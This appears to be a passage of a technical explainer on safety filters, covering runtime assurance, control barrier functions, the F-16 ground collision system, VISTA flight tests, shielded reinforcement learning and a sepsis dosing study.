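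*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a robot whose learned controller may spill a bottle. A fallback controller takes over when a spill looks likely enough to pass a threshold. The researchers set that threshold using only runs that had ended in a spill, so the guarantee covers catching spills. It does not limit how often the fallback takes over when the bottle is safe.

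*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) goes beyond single actions and aims to produce a set of decisions that, with high probability, lies entirely inside the true, unknown set of acceptable ones. The whole set needs to be acceptable because another program usually picks the cheapest or fastest decision from it, and that decision tends to lie at the edge. A set that is acceptable on average will still fail if its cheapest decision is unacceptable. When every decision in the set is acceptable, the program can use any method to choose among them.

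*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds trajectories using a learned model of how a system moves. It adds a conformal allowance to each predicted step and checks whether the enlarged region touches anything unsafe. Guarantees for separate steps weaken quickly when combined. With 50 steps and a 1 per cent chance of a miss at each, the simplest bound guarantees only a 50 per cent chance that the whole run stays within the prediction, so the paper also uses a method that covers the whole run at once. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) also tests whole runs, and keeps a small fixed distance from obstacles in addition to the statistical allowance.

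These guarantees are valid, but they hold only on average across all cases. If a tenth of the cases involve ice, a boundary that holds 99 per cent of the time on dry ground and 59 per cent of the time on ice still achieves 95 per cent overall. The guarantees also don't limit the size of a miss, so the remaining 5 per cent of cases could stray slightly over the boundary or end in a serious accident. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set may contain the next trajectory with the promised probability and still be far from the full range of what the system can do.

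The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases stop resembling the old ones. Using the boundary can cause this, because a robot that must avoid certain places will meet different situations than the robot that supplied the data did.

Conformal prediction is also limited for rare harms, because with *n* past runs it cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 in *n* + 1. That is good enough for spilled bottles, where 99 runs can support a rate of 1 per cent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and a conformal guarantee at that level would take about a billion hour-long runs. For rare and severe harms, designers still need a physical model and a defensible choice of the values that go into it.

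## Enforcing the boundary on vehicles, aircraft and robots

Physical machines usually rely on a safety filter to stay inside the boundary. The filter sits between whatever proposes the actions and the motors, brakes or control surfaces that carry them out. It checks each proposed action and changes only those that would take the machine out of the zone. Some filters switch to a backup controller, some trim the proposed action, and some compute an escape plan at every step.

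### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a verified backup when the system nears a boundary. A component is verified if engineers have shown that it meets its requirements. The unverified controller may be a neural network, another complex program or a human pilot.

The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the cycle that such a system repeats many times a second. The unverified controller proposes an action, and the monitor predicts the state it would produce one step later. The switching condition tests whether the backup, starting from that state, could still keep the system safe. If so, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged; otherwise, the backup acts instead.

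The vehicle in the earlier example approaches a wall at 20 m/s and needs 40 metres to stop. Its backup is full braking, and its monitor checks ten times a second. At 43 metres the controller proposes to hold its speed. One step later the vehicle would be at 41 metres, where full braking still works, so the monitor allows the action. At 41 metres the same proposal would bring the vehicle to 39 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The monitor switches to the backup, and the vehicle stops 1 metre from the wall.

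Designers also have to decide when the first controller gets control back. In an unlatched design, it regains control as soon as the switching condition clears. If it is still steering toward the boundary, control can switch rapidly back and forth, and this "chatter" wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the machine reaching a particular position or a person giving approval.

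For the switching condition, engineers can compute and store in advance the set of states from which the backup works. Checking a state against this set is quick at run time, but computing the set is impractical for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that the run stays within the limits and ends somewhere the machine can remain indefinitely, such as at rest or, for an aeroplane, in a circling pattern. With either method, the set of states that pass is usually smaller than the viability kernel, because it includes only those from which one particular backup works. If the backup only brakes, it will take over even where steering would have avoided the wall.

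Runtime assurance grew out of several decades of research in control theory and computer science. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, has a complex controller, a simple and safe backup controller, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers. The switch passes on the complex controller's command only if the monitor has confirmed that the backup could recover from the result; otherwise, the backup acts. The design is attractive because the safety argument does not depend on the complex controller. If the system starts in a recoverable state, engineers need to show only that the monitor and switch work and that the backup behaves as the monitor's design assumes. They can then update a neural network used as the complex controller without repeating that work. The first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft builds on this design.

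Engineers disagree about how much of the backup they must verify beforehand. Some require a thoroughly verified backup, while others let an unverified program propose escape routes, as long as the monitor checks each route before the machine relies on it. If the program fails to find a new route, the machine follows the last one that passed. Hobbs and colleagues hold that both approaches can give formal guarantees.

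They also warn that the arrangement still requires some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller will trigger the backup constantly, and the safety argument covers only the limits that the monitor checks. For example, a car that always stops before a wall may still run a red light if the monitor doesn't check for red lights.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a runtime assurance system, has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. It treats the pilot as the unverified controller. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if recovery began immediately, and compares that path with stored terrain data. If the path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

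In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit gave audible warnings and his instructor called twice over the radio, but he did not recover. As the instructor called a third time, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The incident is a strong case for guardrails that block as well as warn, because an unconscious pilot cannot act on a warning.

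The developers nevertheless made preventing collisions the system's third priority, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, in that order. To do no harm, the system must not activate if the aircraft is refuelling in the air or flying too slowly, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or select smaller buffers for low flying.

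This order makes sense because false activations could lead pilots to turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. In a 1995 study of how late the system should act, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers then decided that an automatic pull-up does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. At its average rate of descent, the student's aircraft would fall at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

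Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service, and that more than 600 F-16s had the software by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) led the development. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. The total may have risen since, because F-16s still carried the system in March 2026, when a technician was photographed working on it for Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

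The counts are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies. Some earlier crashes also suggest what it might have prevented. The squadron that tested the system lost Major Aaron George in 2001, when he and a photographer, Judson Brohmer, flew into the ground in a jet that lacked it. The squadron's commander said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

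The counts do not show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to act. AFRL also states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Confirming the 98 per cent figure would require a count of the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, as well as the number of saves.

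### Control barrier functions

Auto GCAS doesn't intervene until almost the last moment, then takes full control from the pilot. This suits an emergency, but a warehouse robot that worked the same way would lurch every time it came near a shelf. Control barrier functions instead tighten the limits on a machine gradually as it approaches the edge of its safe region.

A barrier function h gives every state a number, and the zone is the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot that must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, h can be x − 2, where x is the robot's distance from the wall in metres. The function is zero at the edge of the zone and negative outside it.

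Nagumo's theorem requires only that h can be kept from falling at the edge itself, which gives no guidance to a robot 8 metres inside. Some earlier methods required that h never fall anywhere, but then the robot could never move towards the wall at all. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain a less restrictive condition, which in its simplest form is:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

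Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The value of h may decrease no faster than α times its current value, so it may not decrease at all at the edge, where h is zero. In the general version, any function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero can replace αh.

The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. If the controller proposes u₀, the filter solves:

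minimise (u − u₀)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. This kind of problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can easily solve many times a second.

For the robot, u is its commanded speed towards the wall, so dh/dt = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ α(x − 2). The table uses α = 0.5 per second and a controller that always requests 6 m/s.

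| Distance from wall | h | Highest permitted speed | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 | 9 m/s | 6 m/s |
| 10 m | 8 | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | −0.5 | −0.25 m/s | Back away at 0.25 m/s |

Starting at 10 metres, the robot reaches 4.9 metres in two seconds, then approaches the 2-metre line ever more slowly without crossing it. The last row shows the robot after a bump or a sensor error has put it over the line. Ames and colleagues prove that controllers which satisfy the condition bring the system back after noise or modelling errors have pushed it out of the zone, as long as it is still nearby.

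The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 0.5, the filter starts to reduce a request for 6 m/s at 14 metres from the wall. With α = 2, it would start at 5 metres and slow the robot much more sharply.

In this example the robot can change to any speed instantly. Most machines control a force or an acceleration instead, which changes the speed only gradually. Engineers can then apply the condition twice, first to h and then to the slack in the first condition. If both rates are 0.5 per second, a robot moving at 4 m/s at 10 metres has no slack, so it must brake at 2 m/s² or more.

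### Predictive filters and how they compare

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one proposed. The sequence must respect every limit for the next few seconds and end in a state where the machine can remain safe indefinitely. If the filter finds such a sequence, the machine takes the first action. If the search fails at the next step, the machine continues with the previous sequence, which is still safe if the filter's model is accurate.

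Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulation that combines such planning with a Simplex switch. A 50-kilogram spacecraft manoeuvres near another one and must stay at least half a kilometre away and slow down as it gets closer. At each step, the filter passes the main controller's command only if it can find a series of thruster firings that would afterwards bring the craft into an orbit it could follow safely with its thrusters off.

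A predictive filter, which plans ahead, can allow a robot more freedom than a simple barrier function. Suppose a robot is already moving towards the wall at 6 m/s, can brake at 4 m/s², and receives a new command every half second. If it holds its speed when it is 10 metres from the wall, it will be 7 metres away when the next command arrives. It needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it can still stop 2.5 metres from the wall. The predictive filter therefore allows 6 m/s, whereas the barrier function cut the speed to 4 m/s. However, the robot then has to brake hard at 7 metres.

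| | Switching | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must supply | A backup controller, and either a stored set of recoverable states or a model for simulating the backup | The equations of motion, and an h whose condition the machine can always meet | A model that is accurate over the whole plan, and a set of end states where the machine can stay safe |
| What the computer does at each step | Looks up the next state, or simulates the backup from it | Solves a small quadratic program | Searches for a whole sequence of actions |
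| What follows if the model is right | The machine stays where the backup can save it | The machine stays where h ≥ 0, and returns if something pushes it out | The machine always has a safe plan to follow |
| Typical drawback | Abrupt changes and chatter | A suitable h may be hard to find | Heavy computation |

Wang and colleagues point out that switching is the least restrictive option in principle, because it leaves the controller's actions unchanged until the system reaches the boundary. For some simple systems, engineers can write a barrier function by hand, and the filter then needs very little computation. Actuator limits make such a function considerably harder to write.

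### Flight tests on the VISTA F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe to be the first use of barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. They say earlier work on such aircraft was limited to theory and simulation. They used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing advanced autonomy. In five flights at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test points and often tried to break the limits.

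The filter, which the team calls Guardrails, does not solve for the nearest permitted action. It simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees, and sets h to the smallest clearance along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

λ rises from close to 0 far inside the zone, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has control. The constant β sets how late and how sharply control shifts. For example, if λ is 0.75 and the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace while the backup commands 10 away from it, the aircraft rolls away at 2.5 degrees per second.

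| Boundary | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured force overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them, with some bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and did not cross it |
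| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, nose about five degrees down | The aircraft crossed neither |
| Geofence, floor and g-limit | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | The aircraft stayed within the fence and above the floor, with slight overshoots in g |

The results are impressive for a first trial, particularly because a skilled pilot was trying to defeat the filter. In the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so he always kept some control. He regained full control quickly when he turned away from a limit.

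The team's claim of 100 per cent success needs some qualification. The measured g-force slightly exceeded its limit, and the system enforced that limit by clipping the command at 0.2 and 4 g rather than using a real barrier function. At the altitude floor, the filter started acting earlier than necessary. The aircraft lost speed rapidly during some tests, and the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow to prevent this.

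The blending caused the bouncing. When the pilot pushed towards the limit, λ rose and the backup pushed back, which reduced λ and gave the pilot more authority again. A sharper blend or a stronger backup would reduce the bouncing, but the team prioritised keeping the pilot in partial control.

Fourteen test points are also too few to measure reliability. If failures were independent, a filter that failed on one test point in ten would still pass all 14 about 23 per cent of the time. A human pilot flew every test, so the results do not show how the filter would cope with an AI controller, which might probe the limits in ways a person would not. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the results, as chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety technology for robots.

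### How the filters fail, and what engineers do about it

Every guarantee for these filters depends on a model of the machine. VISTA overshot its g-limit because the team had modelled the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. Sensor errors have a similar effect.

A margin can cover small errors, and engineers can handle larger ones by allowing for a range of disturbances, as with the delivery robot on wet paving. Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, so a long backup manoeuvre needs a bigger allowance. Neither method helps if the data are wrong, so Auto GCAS has separate checks that stop it from acting on bad data.

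A barrier function can also require more than the machine can do. A robot that follows the speed limit u = αh has to decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 0.5, this is 2 m/s² at 4 m/s, but 10 m/s² at 20 m/s. The vehicle in the earlier example can brake at only half that rate, so the optimisation would have no solution.

One remedy is to build the zone around a backup controller, as van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*. Engineers start with a small set of states that the machine can certainly remain in, such as standing still at a safe distance. They then add every state from which the backup controller can bring the machine into that set within a fixed time without breaking a limit. Within this zone, the machine always has at least one permitted action, which is the one the backup controller would take.

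The drawback is that the filter requires a lot of computation. With n state variables, it has to solve n + n² differential equations at each step, or 72 for the eight-variable model of VISTA. Blending needs only the first n, but it can cause bouncing. Van Wijk and colleagues propose a compromise that calculates the smallest share of the backup's command that keeps the system safe. In their simulation of a simple vehicle approaching a boundary, the new method avoided the oscillations that blending produced.

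Two boundaries can conflict even if the machine could respect either one alone. If the robot is in a corridor with walls 1.5 metres ahead and 1.5 metres behind, and each wall has a 2-metre margin, the condition for the wall ahead requires it to reverse at 0.25 m/s or more. The condition for the wall behind requires it to move forward at least that fast, so no speed satisfies both.

Designers can avoid some conflicts by handling the boundaries together. The VISTA team used the smallest of the separate h values as a single h, and chose a backup turn that avoids the geofence without changing altitude. Hobbs and colleagues note that integrated designs can find better solutions than separate ones, but cost much more and take much longer to develop. Designers can instead take a modular approach, keeping the monitors separate and dealing with the most critical boundary first. An aircraft about to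 both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace would then pull up first, even if that took it across the geofence.

A machine can also get stuck at the boundary. If the robot's goal is on the far side of the wall, its controller will keep commanding forward motion. At 2 metres the permitted speed nearest to that command is zero, so the robot stands there indefinitely. It might reach the goal by backing up and going round, but the filter never selects reversing because it is further from the command than standing still. Engineers usually fix this by changing the planner rather than the filter. They can give the planner the same map of the boundary, so that it stops producing blocked routes, and have it find a new route whenever the robot stops making progress.

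### When the filter itself destabilises the system

A barrier function can cause a worse failure than deadlock, which leaves the machine useless but stationary. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) found in *When are safety filters safe?* that a barrier function can enforce its own limit perfectly while another part of the system runs out of control, even though the system would have been stable without the filter.

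This can happen because h often describes only part of the state. In one of their simulations, a pole stands on a moving cart and must not lean more than 60 degrees. The filter keeps the pole within this limit by moving the cart, but the cart drifts further and further away because h depends only on the pole's angle.

A simpler example shows why. Let η be a variable that h leaves out, and suppose that it changes according to:

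dη/dt = aη + p, with p ≥ 0

The term p depends on the variables that the filter controls, and the barrier condition keeps p from going negative. If a = −1, η tends to die away by itself and the filter does no harm. If a = 1, η tends to grow, and a positive η could fall only if p were negative, which the filter prevents. Starting from 1, η would exceed 22,000 within ten seconds.

In the simulation with a = 1, the main controller would have stabilised the whole system on its own without crossing the limit. The filter intervened anyway, because the protected variable was falling faster than the barrier condition allowed. This false activation made the system unstable.

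Choi and colleagues recommend analysing the variables that h leaves out before installing a filter. If the system is linear with a single control input and those variables are unstable by themselves, designers should not use this kind of filter.

In other systems, designers can remedy this by adding a second condition to the optimisation that requires the left-out variables to settle. A second actuator makes this easier. With the second condition and an added motor that could turn the pole directly, the pole stayed within 60 degrees and the cart stopped drifting. With only one actuator, the filter's rate constant also mattered. In a version with drag on the cart and a controller designed to stabilise it, the cart still drifted at a rate constant of 2 but settled at 10.

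These simulations use small textbook systems, and it is not clear how often the problem arises in practice. The theorems for nonlinear systems also show only that some permitted command keeps everything bounded, and the main controller may propose a different one. Still, the finding qualifies the claim that engineers can design a safety filter without knowing anything about the main controller. They can do this for the limits written into the filter, but someone has to check how the filter and controller together affect everything else.

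## Keeping a system inside the zone while it learns

The filters on aircraft and robots check a finished controller. Many autonomous systems instead learn how to act by reinforcement learning. The software, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually settles on a policy, or way of choosing actions, that gets as much reward as possible over time. To learn which actions lead to reward, the agent must try some whose effects it does not know, so it may cross a boundary many times during training even if its finished policy stays within it.

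When the delivery robot is 1.4 metres from the wall and moving at 1.2 m/s on dry ground, five of its nine actions lead out of the zone. If it is still learning and picks an action at random one time in ten, it leaves the zone on 5.6 per cent of its steps in that state (0.1 × 5/9), or about once every 18 seconds, even if it chooses perfectly the rest of the time. These mistakes do no harm in a simulator, but a robot that keeps learning in service makes them among pedestrians.

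### Penalties and expected costs

The simplest way to express the boundary is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent crosses it. The agent then weighs the penalty against the gain from crossing. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across a road that saves time worth 5 points a trip but causes a collision once in 100 trips. If the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the robot loses an average of 1 point a trip to collisions, so it still gains 4 points by crossing. Only a penalty above 500 points would deter it, and designers can work that out only if they already know the gain and the collision rate.

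*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey and benchmark, describes further pitfalls. The reward may omit some detail that the agent then exploits. The agent may meet situations after deployment that its training did not cover. It may also learn to act safely while neglecting its task.

A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm and reward in separate accounts. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a cost c for undesirable events and a limit d. The task is to find the policy that solves:

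maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and the sums are over the time steps t. A policy with an expected cost above d is ruled out however much reward it earns, so the robot can no longer take its short cut just because the reward outweighs the cost.

A limit on average cost can allow rare disasters. Ignoring discounting, a policy that produces 99 harmless episodes and one with a cost of 100 has an average cost of 1. So does a policy under which the robot scrapes the kerb in all 100 episodes, at a cost of 1 each time. Both policies satisfy the limit if d = 1. Designers can instead limit the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of episodes, which is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second, but they need to have seen enough disasters to estimate it.

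With either method, the agent learns which actions are harmful by taking them. Krasowski and colleagues class both as soft constraints, which can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and come with no formal guarantee of safety afterwards. But neither method needs a model of the machine or its surroundings, which makes both attractive where mistakes do little harm.

### How a shield is built

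A shield is a safety filter computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment. It removes forbidden actions before the agent takes them, so its protection can begin at the first step of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains how to build one, using the example of a hot-water tank whose heating costs the agent has to learn to minimise.

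Engineers first write the specification in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The specification for the tank requires that it always hold more than 0 and less than 100 litres, and that the inlet valve keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Software translates these rules into an automaton, a state machine that tracks the history needed to check them, such as how long ago the valve moved.

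The engineers also supply an abstract model of what the environment might do. In the tank model, up to 1 litre flows out every second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The model can leave out the heating costs because they don't affect safety. But it has to be conservative, meaning anything the real tank could do must also be possible in the model.

The software then combines the automaton and the model into a game between the system, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any outcome that the model allows. The system loses if the run ever breaks the specification. The software works backwards from the losing states to find the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The winning region is the viability kernel for a finite model and a hostile environment. In each state, the permitted actions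 are those that are certain to keep the system in the winning region.

A small grid illustrates the backward reasoning. A robot works on six cells, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F beneath them. It can wait or move to a neighbouring cell. F is an open stairwell. E is wet, and whatever the robot does there, it may slide east into F. D is a steep ramp where the robot cannot stop or turn back, so it rolls into E.

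| Cell | What a one-step check permits | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wait, east, south | Wait, east |
| B | Wait, west, east, south | Wait, west, east |
| C | Wait, west | Wait, west |
| D (ramp) | East | Nothing |
| E (wet) | Nothing | Nothing |

Five of the six cells are safe while the robot is in them. The software first removes E, because every action there may end in the stairwell. It then removes D, because the only way out of D leads to E. No other cell needs to be removed, so the winning region is A, B and C. A check that looks only one step ahead would let the robot enter D or E, and would detect the problem too late to guarantee that the robot avoids the stairwell.

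The tank works the same way, but its game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may add 6 litres, which would raise a level of 94 litres to the forbidden 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. The proof does not depend on how the agent learns, so engineers can use the same shield with a simple table of values or a large neural network.

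Their experiments were small simulations. In a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, only the unshielded agents broke the rules, and an unshielded agent given large penalties for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the other agents. A simulated car learning to drive round a block never hit a wall with a shield, but was still hitting them at the end of training without one. In the arcade game Seaquest, the shield did not change the agent's performance. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones throughout and usually learned faster. The grid shields used exact models of the grids, though, and exact models are rarely available for real machines.

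### Masking, replacing and projecting

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. Masking acts before, by offering the agent only permitted actions. Replacement and projection correct the agent's choice afterwards if it is unsafe. Replacement substitutes a random safe action or the command of a failsafe controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, as the quadratic program for control barrier functions does.

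Suppose a vehicle can steer between −30 and +30 degrees, but only angles between −10 and +10 are safe at the moment.

| Method | A choice of 24° becomes | A choice of 6° becomes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking by rescaling | 8° | 2° | Hard to do when the safe range has an irregular shape |
| Replacement, random | Any angle from −10° to 10° | 6° | The substitute may have little to do with what the agent was attempting |
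| Replacement, failsafe | For example 0° | 6° | Training contains a disproportionate number of failsafe actions |
| Projection | 10° | 6° | Actions pile up on the boundary |

Masking is simpler when the agent chooses from a short list of separate actions. If it would choose among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe, masking sets that action's probability to 0 and scales the others up to 0.6 and 0.4.

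Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing an upright pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five common learning algorithms, each from ten random starting points, and gave all the methods the same set of safe states. The unshielded agents kept violating the limits even after their performance levelled off, while no shielded agent violated them.

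On the quadrotor, the harder of the two tasks, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened much less often. Small numerical errors sometimes left projection's optimisation without a solution. Projection also tended to leave the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, where fewer safe actions remained for the next step. Masking worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervened improved both replacement and projection, and the penalised agents earned more than the average unshielded agent.

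The mathematics largely guaranteed the zero violations, because the researchers drew the disturbances from the same bounded range that the shield assumed. The ranking of the methods is more informative, but it comes from two low-dimensional tasks. The survey also found few studies of complicated machines and few real-world applications.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A shield that checks only position can keep a car off a wall and still injure the passengers by stopping too hard. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, extend the safety game to limits on speed, acceleration, and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. On a grid with one-second steps, speed is the difference between two successive positions, and acceleration is the difference between two successive speeds:

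acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂

A car at positions 0, 6 and 6 in successive seconds has not hit anything, but its acceleration is 6 − 12 + 0 = −6, which may be well beyond the limit.

The shield therefore has to remember earlier positions. For an acceleration limit, it needs the current and previous positions, because acceleration is calculated from these two and the next one. For a jerk limit, it needs three positions. Cano and colleagues prove that this much memory always suffices and that some problems require all of it. The computation grows quickly with the number of positions remembered. A 41-by-41 grid has 1,681 positions, about 2.8 million pairs and about 4.8 billion triples, although a slow car can reach only a small fraction of these combinations.

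Solving the position limit first, then speed, then acceleration can reduce the work, because each stage discards any history that the previous stage ruled out. On one large grid this took 24 seconds, while a method that handled all the limits at once had not finished after 60 seconds. Where the early stages ruled out nothing, the two methods took about the same time, and neither could solve one version with higher speeds and looser limits.

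In the simulated runs, shields with more kinds of limit kept the cars further inside all of those limits, but the cars took longer to finish. A hand-written policy drove the cars, so the results show how much computation such shields need and how they change driving, but not how an agent would learn behind one.

### When the model is uncertain or learned

Every shield described so far depends on its abstract model. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any run in which the environment departs from the model as a win for the system, so the shield's guarantee does not apply to those runs.

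Engineers can allow for a wider range of disturbances, but then the shield permits fewer actions, as with the delivery robot on wet paving. They can also start with a small trusted region and enlarge it as data arrive, but the guarantee is then only probabilistic. A probabilistic shield permits actions whose estimated risk is low enough. It might let the robot cross the wet cell if it slid there only once in a million steps, which an ordinary shield would forbid.

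However, small risks at each step add up over a run, as they do in conformal prediction, so the limit also has to apply to the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) addresses guarantees that hold with a stated probability, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) covers shields that can adapt.

The difficulty is greater when the system learns the model itself. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Errors build up over long imagined sequences, and an optimiser tends to favour actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose a learned model correctly flags 99 out of 100 dangerous actions, and the one it misses earns a high reward. An agent that seeks reward is likely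 to find that action and repeat it, so the model could still permit frequent harm.

A shield that uses the same learned model as the agent offers little protection against that model's errors. If the model no longer includes an obstacle behind a parked van, the agent plans a path through the obstacle and the shield approves it. Engineers can reduce the risk of this common-mode failure by giving the shield its own sensors or a simpler, separately checked model.

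### A limit on changes in drug dose

Medicine has few of the abstract models that a safety game needs, but people can sometimes agree on the edge of a zone without knowing the best choice within it. In *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post about a medical AI system, researchers acknowledge that nobody necessarily knows the ideal dose of fluids or blood-pressure drugs for a given patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians on the team could still identify extreme underdosing and overdosing as clearly dangerous.

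In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) studied a different danger, sudden changes in dose. They retrained a published system that recommends fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The system learned from the records of past patients in American hospitals rather than by experimenting on patients, so the only risk came from the finished policy.

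The system chose among five levels of vasopressor, from none to a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Clinicians normally change the dose gradually. Sharp changes act quickly because norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes. A rapid fall in dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, and a rapid rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. But the system chose each dose based on the patient's current condition, and nothing in its training discouraged it from jumping between none and the highest level in one step.

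Jia and colleagues included the change from the previous dose in the patient information given to the system. They also added a term to the training objective that penalised jumps between no dose and the highest dose level.

| Policy | Patients with the largest jump, out of 2,160 | Share | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 | 2.6% | 7.16 |
| Original system | 756 | 35% | 10.9 |
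| Modified system | 170 | 7.9% | 8.07 |

The modification removed more than three-quarters of the jumps. But the penalty only discourages jumps, and the modified system still recommended them for three times as many patients as the clinicians did. It also kept only about a quarter of the original system's advantage over the clinicians in estimated value, an average score based mainly on survival and measures of organ failure. That estimate comes from a model fitted to past records, and the researchers did not test either system on patients, so the advantage may not be real.

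An external cap could have prevented every such jump, but it could not have found a suitable dose instead. The limit therefore had to be built into the system, as in the York example of an intrinsic control. An absolute ban might also be too strict, since clinicians themselves made the jump for 57 patients, possibly with good reason in some cases.

A follow-up by Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, places the system in a hospital routine where the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the system's recommendation, and then decides. The doctor can therefore reject a jump in dose that the training penalty failed to prevent.

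### Do shields make learners too cautious or too dependent?

When a shield is too cautious, the cause is usually its abstract model. Suppose the model of the six-cell grid did not distinguish cell B from the wet cell E below it. The shield would have to treat both as slippery and could permit only waiting at A. The robot would stay there indefinitely, safe but useless. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a car with an overly conservative safety check could likewise stand at the roadside forever.

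The evidence suggests that a shield with a good model need not have this effect. Shielded agents in both sets of experiments generally learned at least as fast as unshielded ones, probably because they had fewer actions to explore. This may not hold in every setting, because an agent that never makes a dangerous move may learn less about how its machine behaves.

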